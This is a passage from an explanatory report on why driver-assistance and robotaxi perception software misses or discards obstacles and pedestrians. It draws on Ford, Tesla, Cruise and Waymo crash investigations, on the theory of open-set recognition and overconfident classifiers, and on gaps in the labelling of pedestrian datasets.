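| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle recorded | Confidence (0 to 5) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 | None |
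| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | Stationary, at contact | 0 | Software requested a warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. A low-resolution image from the Ford's forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra about 30 metres away, but the camera software registered no threat at any point. The NTSB infers that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from radar alone, and that this may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

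The software seems to have missed the Elantra for most of the approach and discarded it at the end. The late detection mattered more than the threshold, because with 0.4 seconds left, even instant full braking would have cut the impact speed by only about 9 mph.

It is uncertain from the log how long the software missed the Elantra. According to the NTSB, the entry "no vehicle" means that the software had detected nothing within 150 metres. But the Genesis was only 71 metres away at 1.8 seconds and can't have left that range by the next reading. Either the software had lost the Genesis as well, or the entry means only that it had chosen no lead vehicle. In that second case, the software could have been tracking the Elantra earlier without placing it in the Ford's lane, an easier mistake to make on a curve like the one where the crash happened.

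The same image shows what looks like a person standing beside the Elantra. The Mach-E's emergency braking responds to pedestrians only up to 50 mph, so at 72 mph it would not have braked for that person even if the system had classified them correctly.

### San Antonio: a car missed or dismissed

Eight days earlier, another Mach-E had hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda. The Ford driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen.

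This time the computer that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the computer had suddenly lost power. The missing data would have shown whether the camera or radar detected the Honda, how confident the software was, and whether it classified the Honda as moving or stationary. Two other devices on the car recorded that emergency braking was switched on and that the software never requested it.

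In a footnote, the NTSB explains the missing request by stating that the system "did not detect a forward hazard", but the data don't establish this. The Philadelphia car's devices also recorded that emergency braking was on and never requested, yet its software had detected the Elantra. Its confidence in the detection was too low to trigger braking. The San Antonio sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it in good time, with emergency braking discarding the detection as too uncertain and the cruise control ignoring the car because it was stationary.

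The fix depends on which of these happened. Ford could change the threshold or the speed rule, though this would cause more phantom braking. Neither change would help if the sensors missed the Honda.

Even late braking could have saved the Honda's driver. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it braked at full force from 146 feet (45 metres) away. Citing a study of US crash data, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. A system that brakes only at high confidence loses this benefit if it reaches that confidence too late.

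The NTSB did not treat either failure as surprising, since the test programmes that rated the Mach-E had never tested a car against a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph. It listed the driver's inattention first in the probable cause of each crash. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it instead cited the driver's speeding and Ford's decision to let the system run so far above the speed limit. It recommended that Ford stop drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, tighten the system's speed control and improve its monitoring of the driver. It did not recommend changing the confidence threshold or the rule about stationary vehicles.

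NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. In its preliminary view, the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes.

### Tesla and the crossing trucks

Similar rules had already contributed to two crashes in Florida that killed drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, also a driver-assistance system. In May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, a Model 3 hit a trailer in almost the same way at 69 mph.

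Tesla had designed the Model S's collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck* (2017), the cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera had detected but couldn't classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. The cruise control could therefore, in principle, have braked for a trailer seen from the side without labeling it correctly. But the log contains no sign that the car detected any vehicle or object before the crash. The simplest reading is that the software missed the trailer, although the log might not include detections that the software had already rejected.

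The Delray Beach crash looks more like a case of a discarded detection. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports Tesla's explanation that the vision system did not "consistently detect and track" the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar data. Emergency braking required that match. The word "consistently" suggests that the camera picked up the truck at least some of the time. Tesla added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. Investigators had the camera footage but relied on Tesla's account of how the vision software behaved.

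Radar has much the same problem with crossing trucks as with stationary cars. A truck crossing at a right angle moves sideways, so almost all of the closing speed comes from the approaching car, and by speed alone the truck's radar return looks like that of a building or sign. This follows from the physics of radar and is not a finding of either investigation, but it would help explain why the radar didn't confirm the truck.

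Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms sharply if their errors are independent, much as requiring several detections in a row does. But the system can then brake only for what both sensors can recognize. If the camera detects a real obstacle in 90 percent of frames and the radar in 50 percent, both will detect it in only 45 percent, again assuming independence. A crossing trailer is hard for both sensors to recognize, so the rule works worst in that case.

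Tesla replied that these functions were not designed to respond to crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speed. When NHTSA asked other manufacturers after the Williston crash, none claimed that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was designed for crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect. Tesla began warning inattentive drivers more often, but the NTSB also wanted the company to restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for. Tesla argued that drivers were responsible for choosing a suitable road. The Delray Beach driver was using Autopilot on a road with 34 junctions and driveways in five miles.

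### Cruise: losing a pedestrian, then misreading the impact

Unlike Tesla and Ford, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

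Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled the timeline below from the redacted public version in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | About 5.5 | Software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
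| −5.3 | About 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | Still rising | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | Software drops her track; it picks her up only intermittently from here on |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 | Software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
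| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her; software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

At first the software tracked and classified her correctly, but it misjudged the danger. The car accelerated while she was walking across its lane because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out, however, that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the next lane as the Nissan approached her. The software had predicted both of their paths but did not account for a possible collision between them. It apparently checked for collisions with its own car but not for collisions between other road users that could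 push someone into its path.

The software stopped tracking her about a second after the Nissan hit her, and for the next 1.7 seconds it classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. The tracker may have failed because a person carried along on the front of a car doesn't look or move like someone walking, but the public analysis doesn't establish the cause. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track her through such an event. Koopman objects that a system should still account for a pedestrian whom a car has just hit a few feet away.

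The car eventually braked because another part of the software detected "occupied space" ahead and presumed that it might be a vulnerable road user. This class-agnostic obstacle detection worked as intended, and Koopman counts it among the things that went right. But the software didn't send its braking command until about half a second after the woman entered the lane. Exponent found that braking when she entered would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The distances support this, since she was 6.6 metres away and hard braking from 18.4 mph takes about 4 metres.

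The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over and clear the road. This happened partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area right next to it. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent named three errors behind the decision to move: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

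A side camera also showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. One front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent reported that no hardware or software had failed, but accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman takes these two statements together as evidence of a design flaw. The car waited a twentieth of a second, and he argues that it should have waited for a human to approve any further movement. His interpretation is independent, but it relies on data that Cruise and its contractor selected and partly redacted, so it does not independently verify the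 evidence.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its fleet for a software change intended to keep a car stationary after a similar crash. The change would not have helped the car anticipate the first impact or keep track of the pedestrian.

### Harmless objects and unsafe scenes

Waymo's recalls involve a more basic judgement about which objects a car may hit. A car that avoided every object would stop for leaves and plastic bags, so the software needs to estimate how much harm a collision would do. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. In its recall filing, Waymo explained that a car could hit a pole if the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software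 already had the pole in its records, so better detection would not have helped. Waymo changed the scoring and the map in all 672 of its cars.

A year later, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because the cars could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. It had already installed the fix. These objects are thin and often hang across an otherwise open lane, so the software can easily miss them or treat them as less of an obstacle than they are.

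Two recalls in 2026 involved hazards that software may miss even if it identifies each object correctly. Waymo's recall concerned closed construction zones, where software can label every cone and sign and still fail to recognize that the road is closed. The recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, concerned smoke at a fire scene. Smoke isn't an obstacle in the usual sense, and a filter that removes it as sensor noise may remove the main clue that there is a fire ahead.

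In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind an SUV near a primary school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the software detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, none of the four failures occurred, and the car had too little time to stop. A driver who can't see behind a parked SUV can still slow down in case a child is there, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving cautiously enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

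### How a failure comes to be investigated

Driver-assistance software failures are usually investigated only when the driver fails too. NHTSA's review of Ford's systems found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash. Many of these reports came from owners who had expected the cruise control to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle and had to brake hard themselves. The reports are unverified, and not all of them concern detection. Still, they suggest that for every investigated crash, there are many times when the software did not respond to a vehicle but the driver was paying attention. Investigators mostly see the cases with a drunk or distracted driver, which makes it easy to blame the driver alone.

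Some crashes are never reported to the authorities. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post by the driver on an owners' forum. The law requires Ford to report such crashes to NHTSA, but the data its cars send to the company did not show whether the airbags had gone off. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of driver-assistance crashes is probably incomplete, and that manufacturers differ in how they find out about crashes and how many they report. A company that monitors its cars more closely can therefore look worse in the database than one that monitors them less, because it finds and reports more crashes.

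Investigators may not learn an important part of what happened, even in a well-known crash. Cruise (2024), a report by the company's outside lawyers, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the day after the crash. Staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but in several of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Without that part of the video, the robotaxi would have appeared only to brake hard for someone hurt by another person's bad driving.

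Recall records can also leave out failures that come from deliberate design choices, such as a high confidence threshold or a rule to ignore stationary vehicles, because a recall depends on finding a defect. NHTSA closed its Williston investigation partly because it had found no incident in which Tesla's systems had failed to perform as designed. By that standard, a car that ignores a crossing truck is not defective if its manufacturer never designed it to respond to one.

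## Why a fixed list of categories misreads unfamiliar objects

Crash investigators can establish that driving software mislabeled an object or kept changing its label, but they can seldom explain why. The published log from the Tempe crash, for example, includes the labels Uber's software assigned but not the scores behind them. Much of the explanation comes from how classifiers work in general. Most are closed-set classifiers, which must assign every object to one of a fixed list of classes, even if it fits none of them.

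### How scores become a label

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) ÷ [e^(score of class 1) + … + e^(score of class K)]

Here e is about 2.718 and K is the number of classes. Suppose a network with three classes scores the man wheeling a rubbish bin across the road at 2.0 for vehicle, 1.8 for bicycle and 1.0 for pedestrian. The three exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 2.72, which add up to 16.16, so the probabilities are about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. If the software passes on only the most probable class, the planner receives the label "vehicle".

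A tenth of a second later, the bin has turned slightly, so the vehicle score falls by 0.15 and the bicycle score rises by 0.15. The probabilities become 0.39 for vehicle and 0.44 for bicycle, and the label flips although the evidence has barely changed. In Uber's test car, a flip like this also made path prediction ignore the object's earlier positions. The switching between "vehicle" and "other" at Tempe would fit this mechanism, but nobody outside the company can check without the scores.

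Softmax also loses information, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8.0, −8.2 and −9.0 might indicate that the object resembles nothing on the list, yet they give the same three probabilities as before. Some detectors avoid this by scoring each class separately, so every score can be low at once. But the software may then discard the object because its scores fall below the confidence threshold.

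### Confidence far from the training data

If all three of the man's original scores were multiplied by five, to 10, 9 and 5, the probability of "vehicle" would rise from 0.46 to 0.73. Multiplying the original scores by 25 would raise it above 0.99, even though the order of the classes would stay the same and there would be no new information about the man.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of neural network can classify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any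 input by a larger and larger number moves it outwards in a straight line until it enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the top score and the others grows with distance, and softmax converts this gap into a probability that approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

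Temperature scaling and reject options don't fix this overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant before softmax, but the gap between scores grows without limit as an input gets farther from the training data, so no constant is large enough. A reject option lets the classifier abstain when its confidence is low, but here its confidence is high. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem by computing scores from an input's closeness to stored examples. An input far from all of them gets roughly the same probability for every class.

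The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires inputs that can grow indefinitely and a pixel has a maximum brightness. They cite other researchers' reports of overconfidence on unfamiliar images, so the effect is real, but the proof doesn't show how confident a particular car's network will be about a mattress in the road. Training can reduce this overconfidence. When they added noise images to the training set and penalized confident answers on them, the network also became less confident on unrelated photographs.

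The survey *Learning and the Unknown* states that "uncertain is not unknown". A network can assign low confidence to its classification of an ordinary cyclist in the rain and high confidence to its classification of something it has never processed before. The survey holds that a reject option is therefore not enough, and neither is a catch-all class for everything of no interest.

### Objects trained into the background

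Catch-all classes cause a separate problem in detectors, which must find objects before classifying them. During training, a detector proposes many boxes in each picture, and software compares them with boxes drawn by human annotators. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) describes a typical rule. If a proposed box and the nearest annotated box share less than half of their combined area, the proposed box counts as background, and training penalizes the network for reporting an object there.

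Annotators usually draw boxes only for the classes on their list. A handcart or a goat without a box then becomes a training example of background, and, as *GOOD* (2022) explains, the detector in use treats similar objects as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that such detectors "explicitly learn not to detect unlabeled object classes". The same problem can affect familiar classes. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) gives the example of a group of people in which annotators have marked only a few, so the others count as background in training.

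An "unknown" label in the classifier can't fix this, because the classifier only processes regions that the detector proposes. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) also notes that the software can't identify an unknown object in a region it never proposed.

*Learning to Detect Every Thing* tested how much detectors miss unfamiliar objects because training treats anything unlabeled as background. Its developers trained two detectors on the same 20 classes of object in everyday photographs, one of them in the standard way. For the other, they cut out the labeled objects and pasted them onto an enlarged small patch of the same picture, which was unlikely to contain unlabeled objects. On classes outside the 20, average recall (the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter standards for a correct box) was 10.9 percent for the standard detector and 30.8 percent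 for the other. The standard detector found most of the bears, presumably because they resemble the dogs and cows it had trained on, but almost no carrots or neckties. The photographs weren't driving scenes, but the training rule is the same.

In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) ran a standard detector on photographs in which they had annotated 1,853 objects outside its 80 classes. They calculated how far the detector's confidence scores for one group would have to shift, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match its scores for another. This distance was 0.530 between known objects and background, but only 0.126 between unknown objects and background, so a threshold high enough to remove the background will remove many unknown objects too. The detector still contained information that could help distinguish them, and Zhang and colleagues raised the distance between unknown objects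 and background to 0.538 by combining confidence with activity in one of the network's hidden layers and the size and position of each box.

Developers can also make the training targets less absolute. *If It Moves, Radar Knows* (2026) describes a radar detector whose designers randomly hid half of the annotated boxes during training. They gave a cluster of radar points in a hidden box a target of 0.75 instead of 1. They gave a sizeable cluster that matched no box a target of 0.5 instead of 0, because it could be clutter or an unannotated object.

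### What can be proved about recognizing the unknown

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer et al., 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which new classes turn up in use and the classifier must be able to reject objects that belong to no known class. Closed-set recognition assumes that training covers every class that can occur later.

Scheirer and colleagues' definition of open-set recognition depends on "open space", the part of the input space far from any training example. A classifier might separate dogs from birds and frogs with a straight boundary. It would then label everything on the dogs' side a dog, however distant, including a raccoon. Open space risk is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies in open space. Open-set recognition means finding the classifier that minimizes this risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training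 data. Lowering the risk can increase the errors, because a boundary tight enough to exclude the raccoon will also exclude some unusual dogs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class.

Whether any such method can be relied on depends on what one assumes about the data. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied this question for out-of-distribution objects, those unlike anything in the training data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known classes, gets ever closer, as the training data grow, to the lowest error its type of model can achieve. It must do so for every combination of known and unknown data within an allowed range. Garov and Chaudhuri extended the analysis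 in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025).

| Assumption about known and unknown data | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of the two has a smooth distribution | Yes |

Overlap means the same sensor reading can come from either a known or an unknown object. At 60 metres, the few lidar points from the man with the bin could match those from a signpost. The best answer for such a reading depends on how common unknown objects are, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain none.

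The problem remains even when known and unknown data don't overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't fix the boundary between them. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in this case for models of limited capacity that could flag any input as unknown and can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as known. For fully connected networks, they found it learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value. Garov and Chaudhuri then showed that the obstacle persists even if the algorithm can use any classifier and any amount of data.

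A minimum distance solves this, because the algorithm can accept an input as known if it lies within that distance of some training example and reject everything else. But the amount of data it needs for a given accuracy can't be fixed in advance unless the known data also have a limited spread.

Choosing a better threshold does not solve the problem either. In an extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues obtained similar impossibility results for a measure that uses no threshold and depends only on whether known inputs rank above unknown ones. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

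These theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri point out that practical methods do reasonably well, perhaps because real data are easier than the theory allows. A developer can still build a useful detector of strange objects, but can't promise that it will catch every kind. The theory also suggests that a person bent over a bin, who is close to several known classes, is harder to flag as strange than a sofa in the road, which is very different from anything in the training data.

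### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

A car that could perfectly detect unfamiliar objects would still need a way to decide when to brake. It can safely drive through a plastic bag drifting across the road, though the bag's odd shape may be unlike anything in the training data. Hitting a familiar object, such as the opening door of a parked car, could kill the person getting out.

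Taha and colleagues' harmful-or-harmless labels only partly address this distinction. They label an object harmful if it is within a zone ahead of the car that extends as far as the car travels in two seconds, plus a fixed minimum. They accept that harm also depends on what the object is but left that out for simplicity, so the bag would count as harmful if it drifted into the zone.

A self-driving car needs to estimate how bad a collision would be, and knowing the object's category helps. Waymo's software estimated this with a damage score, and in Phoenix it gave a utility pole too low a score.

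### When to brake without being sure

A car that can't be certain has to weigh two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a detection is a real hazard, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_hit the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if there is no hazard. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_hit. Braking is the cheaper choice when

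p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_hit)

If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a collision is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. Hitting a plastic bag might be only a tenth as bad as braking for nothing, so the car should brake for one only above 91 percent, which would hardly ever happen.

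Under this rule, acting on the most probable label is often wrong. The man with the bin had a 0.17 probability of being a pedestrian. If we treat that as the probability that he will walk into the car's path, it is far above 1 percent, so the car should slow down even though his label is "vehicle". A planner that receives only the label can't make this calculation. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in a hundred detections with p = 0.01 is real. If the man's scores are multiplied by five, his pedestrian probability drops to about 0.005, which is below 1 percent, so the car doesn't slow down.

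The rule seems to call for braking for almost anything, but false detections far outnumber real hazards. As an invented example, suppose a fleet's sensors produce a million false detections, from steam, spray and reflections, for every 100 real hazards.

| Setting | Real hazards that trigger braking | False alarms | Share of braking that is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: passes 60% of real hazards and 0.01% of spurious detections | 60 | 100 | 38% |
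| Loose: passes 95% of real hazards and 2% of spurious detections | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The loose setting rejects 98 percent of the spurious detections, but 199 out of 200 times it brakes, there is no hazard. Compared with the strict setting, it catches 35 more hazards and raises 19,900 more false alarms, or nearly 570 for each extra hazard caught. It is still the better choice if hitting a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

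The looser setting stops being worthwhile once enough false alarms cause crashes. Suppose a hit counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless hard stop counts as 1, for discomfort and delay. If one needless stop in 100 also leads to a rear-end crash that counts as 500, the average harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to 6. The extra 19,900 false alarms then add about 119,000 units of harm, while the hits avoided save only 35,000, so the strict setting is better. Uber and Ford both cited false alarms as a reason for holding back braking. This calculation supports their concern, but not any particular threshold they chose.

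A single fixed threshold is crude, however. When no vehicle is close behind, needless braking does little harm, so the car could brake on weaker evidence. Easing off the accelerator is less harmful than a hard stop, so a car could do that early and brake fully only once p has risen. The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision entirely. When braking can only reduce the impact speed, C_hit should be the harm that braking would avoid.

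Measured false alarm rates for unfamiliar objects are high even under favourable conditions. Ilyas and colleagues ran a detector trained only on ordinary street classes on a set of web pictures of road anomalies, and counted anything it found as an unknown object. It found 445 of the 731 unusual objects and produced 6,772 false positives. After they trained it on street scenes with artificial oddities inserted, it found 419, with 1,222 false positives. That is a large improvement, but there were still about three false positives for every correct detection, in pictures chosen for their anomalies. The ratio would be far worse on an ordinary road, where nearly every frame contains no anomaly. Not every false positive would make a car brake, though, since tracking would filter out some of them.

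### Would a longer list help?

Developers can address much of this by adding classes and data. A class for people pushing things would give the man with the bin his own label and a sensible path prediction. More examples also mean that fewer objects are far from anything familiar, and training no longer teaches the system to treat newly annotated classes as background. Software can clearly improve at recognizing a particular kind of object. Uber's repaired version, for example, reportedly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres.

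Scheirer and colleagues provide a way to put a number on the gain. They define a problem's openness as

1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (classes met in use + classes to be recognized))

If a road has 1,000 kinds of object and the software is trained to recognize 10 of them, openness is 86 percent. Training it to recognize 100 improves openness to 57 percent, but the software still has no category for the other 900 kinds. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100 percent for almost any unconstrained real-world task.

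The usual objection to adding more classes is that no list can be complete. *Data collection from highways* (2026) lists animals, lost loads, farm machinery, carts and oversized loads as things a traffic engineer may have no trained detector for, and no annotated data to train one. *If It Moves, Radar Knows* says that no fixed set of categories or finite training set can cover every moving object on the road. Familiar things also combine in new ways. A class for people pushing bicycles wouldn't necessarily cover someone pushing a wheelchair loaded with shopping.

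Open-vocabulary detectors try to avoid a fixed list by matching parts of an image to written descriptions, so a user can add a category by typing its name. But someone still has to think of the name, and as Ilyas and colleagues observe, nobody knows ahead of time what an unknown object will be. According to *MSPL* (2025), training also causes these detectors to treat unlabelled objects as background, as it does in fixed-list detectors.

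In one test, the number of classes a detector was trained on mattered less than how training treated unlabelled objects. *Learning to Detect Every Thing* trained a detector on only 20 classes, with no unlabelled objects hidden in the training backgrounds. On a separate collection of videos with many kinds of object, this detector had a higher average recall than a standard one trained on 80 classes.

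## Tests of which pedestrians are missed

Detectors also miss people, even though every developer's list of classes includes pedestrians. Which people a detector finds depends partly on whom annotators drew boxes around in its training scenes and what labels they chose. Some researchers run detectors on recorded images and count the people the detectors miss. Others drive production cars towards dummies on a closed track, which produces far fewer cases but tests everything from the sensor to the brakes.

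### Labelling a person with a bicycle

An annotator could reasonably draw one box or two around a woman pushing a bicycle. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from a bicycle and an e-scooter, has five classes, which are pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooterist, stationary bicycle and stationary e-scooter. A rider and bicycle together count as one cyclist, but someone pushing a vehicle counts as "two separate objects: a pedestrian and a vehicle". The pushed bicycle presumably goes under "stationary bicycle", since no other class covers a bicycle without a rider. If so, a moving bicycle is labelled as stationary, and path prediction depends most on whether an object is moving.

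Other datasets divide people and bicycles differently. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot" and has separate classes for bicycles and for small vehicles such as electric scooters. Waymo's public research dataset labels boxes as vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist or unknown, according to the software documentation in py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*. Waymo also labels individual pixels in a smaller set of images, with separate categories for bicycle, pedestrian and cyclist. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that some datasets, including LLVIP, count cyclists as pedestrians.

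| Dataset | Rider on a bicycle | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| *MicroVision* | Cyclist | Pedestrian, plus a vehicle |
| *Mixed Signals* | Bicycle has its own class | Pedestrian, on a literal reading; bicycle has its own class |
| Waymo, boxes | Cyclist | No class for the bicycle, other than "unknown" |
| Waymo, pixels | Cyclist | Separate categories exist for person and bicycle |
| LLVIP | Pedestrian | Presumably pedestrian |

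These rules can teach a detector to merge a person with a bicycle. Suppose a cyclist seen from the side fills a box 1.7 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, and the rider alone fills one 0.6 metres wide and 1.4 metres high. The smaller box covers about 29 percent of the larger one, and training usually requires at least half for a match. Every labelled cyclist therefore trains the network not to report a separate box for a person with a bicycle around them. But someone pushing a bicycle is labelled as two objects, so the network has to report the person separately. It must tell the two cases apart from details such as where the legs are, which may be impossible at a distance or in the dark. Most recordings probably also contain far more cyclists than people pushing bicycles, so the network sees more examples of the merged box.

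Detecting a walker and a bicycle as separate objects can also cause problems. Detectors usually delete the lower-scoring of two boxes that overlap heavily, on the assumption that both show the same object. With similar rough dimensions, a walker's box and a bicycle's box share only about a quarter of their combined area, so both would normally survive. The tracker then receives a pedestrian and a bicycle less than a metre apart. If the lidar returns a single cluster of points for both, the software has to match the cluster to one of them, and if the match alternates from frame to frame, the label would too. That could produce label switching like that in the Tempe log, though the NTSB published nothing that would confirm it.

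Speed could help software with these cases. In *nuScenes* (2020), a dataset from the United States and Singapore, moving pedestrians averaged 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles averaged 4. Herzberg crossed at about 1.6 metres per second, which would be unusually slow for a bicycle. But the software can use speed this way only if it keeps an object's history.

Training on several datasets adds contradictory labels, because LLVIP labels riders as pedestrians and *MicroVision* labels them as cyclists. Annotators also make mistakes. In the Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* found a box around someone barely distinguishable from the background, while clearly visible riders had no box, so training treated them as background.

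*MicroVision*'s annotators corrected a model's suggestions, retrained the model and repeated the cycle until they had covered the whole dataset. This spared them from drawing many boxes by hand, but they could only correct the errors they noticed, and a plausible "cyclist" box around a woman walking beside her bicycle is easy to overlook.

### People with few examples or no class

The *nuScenes* annotators used 23 categories, but the dataset's standard detection task has only ten. Its developers merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The table shows what happened to the categories for people.

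| Category in *nuScenes* | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | None |

Rarity alone doesn't explain the result, because the developers merged police officers into the pedestrian class even though police officers have fewer boxes than strollers. They could have done the same with wheelchair users, whom a car must avoid just as carefully. The category for things that people push or pull, which would fit the bin from the earlier example, also has no class in the detection task.

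A network trained only on the ten classes will learn to treat wheelchair users as background too, unless the training software masks them out. The detector may still report some of them as pedestrians because they look similar, but the benchmark score doesn't measure how often.

The 503 wheelchair boxes contradict the claim in *X World* (2021) that people with disabilities were "entirely absent" from large datasets, although they represent fewer than 503 people, because the same person appears in successive frames. The paper's broader argument, that combinations of rare conditions are even rarer, is more convincing. A dataset with few wheelchair users will have hardly any who are crossing a junction at night. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined the attributes of more than 90,000 people in driving datasets and found that children,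 wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices were extremely underrepresented.

Similar gaps exist for posture and occlusion. Pedestrians in *nuScenes* are rarely sitting. When the developers trained one of their camera-based detectors, they left out every object that was less than 40 percent visible. That may make training more stable, but the detector never trains on people who are mostly hidden behind a parked car.

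### Miss rates by age and skin tone

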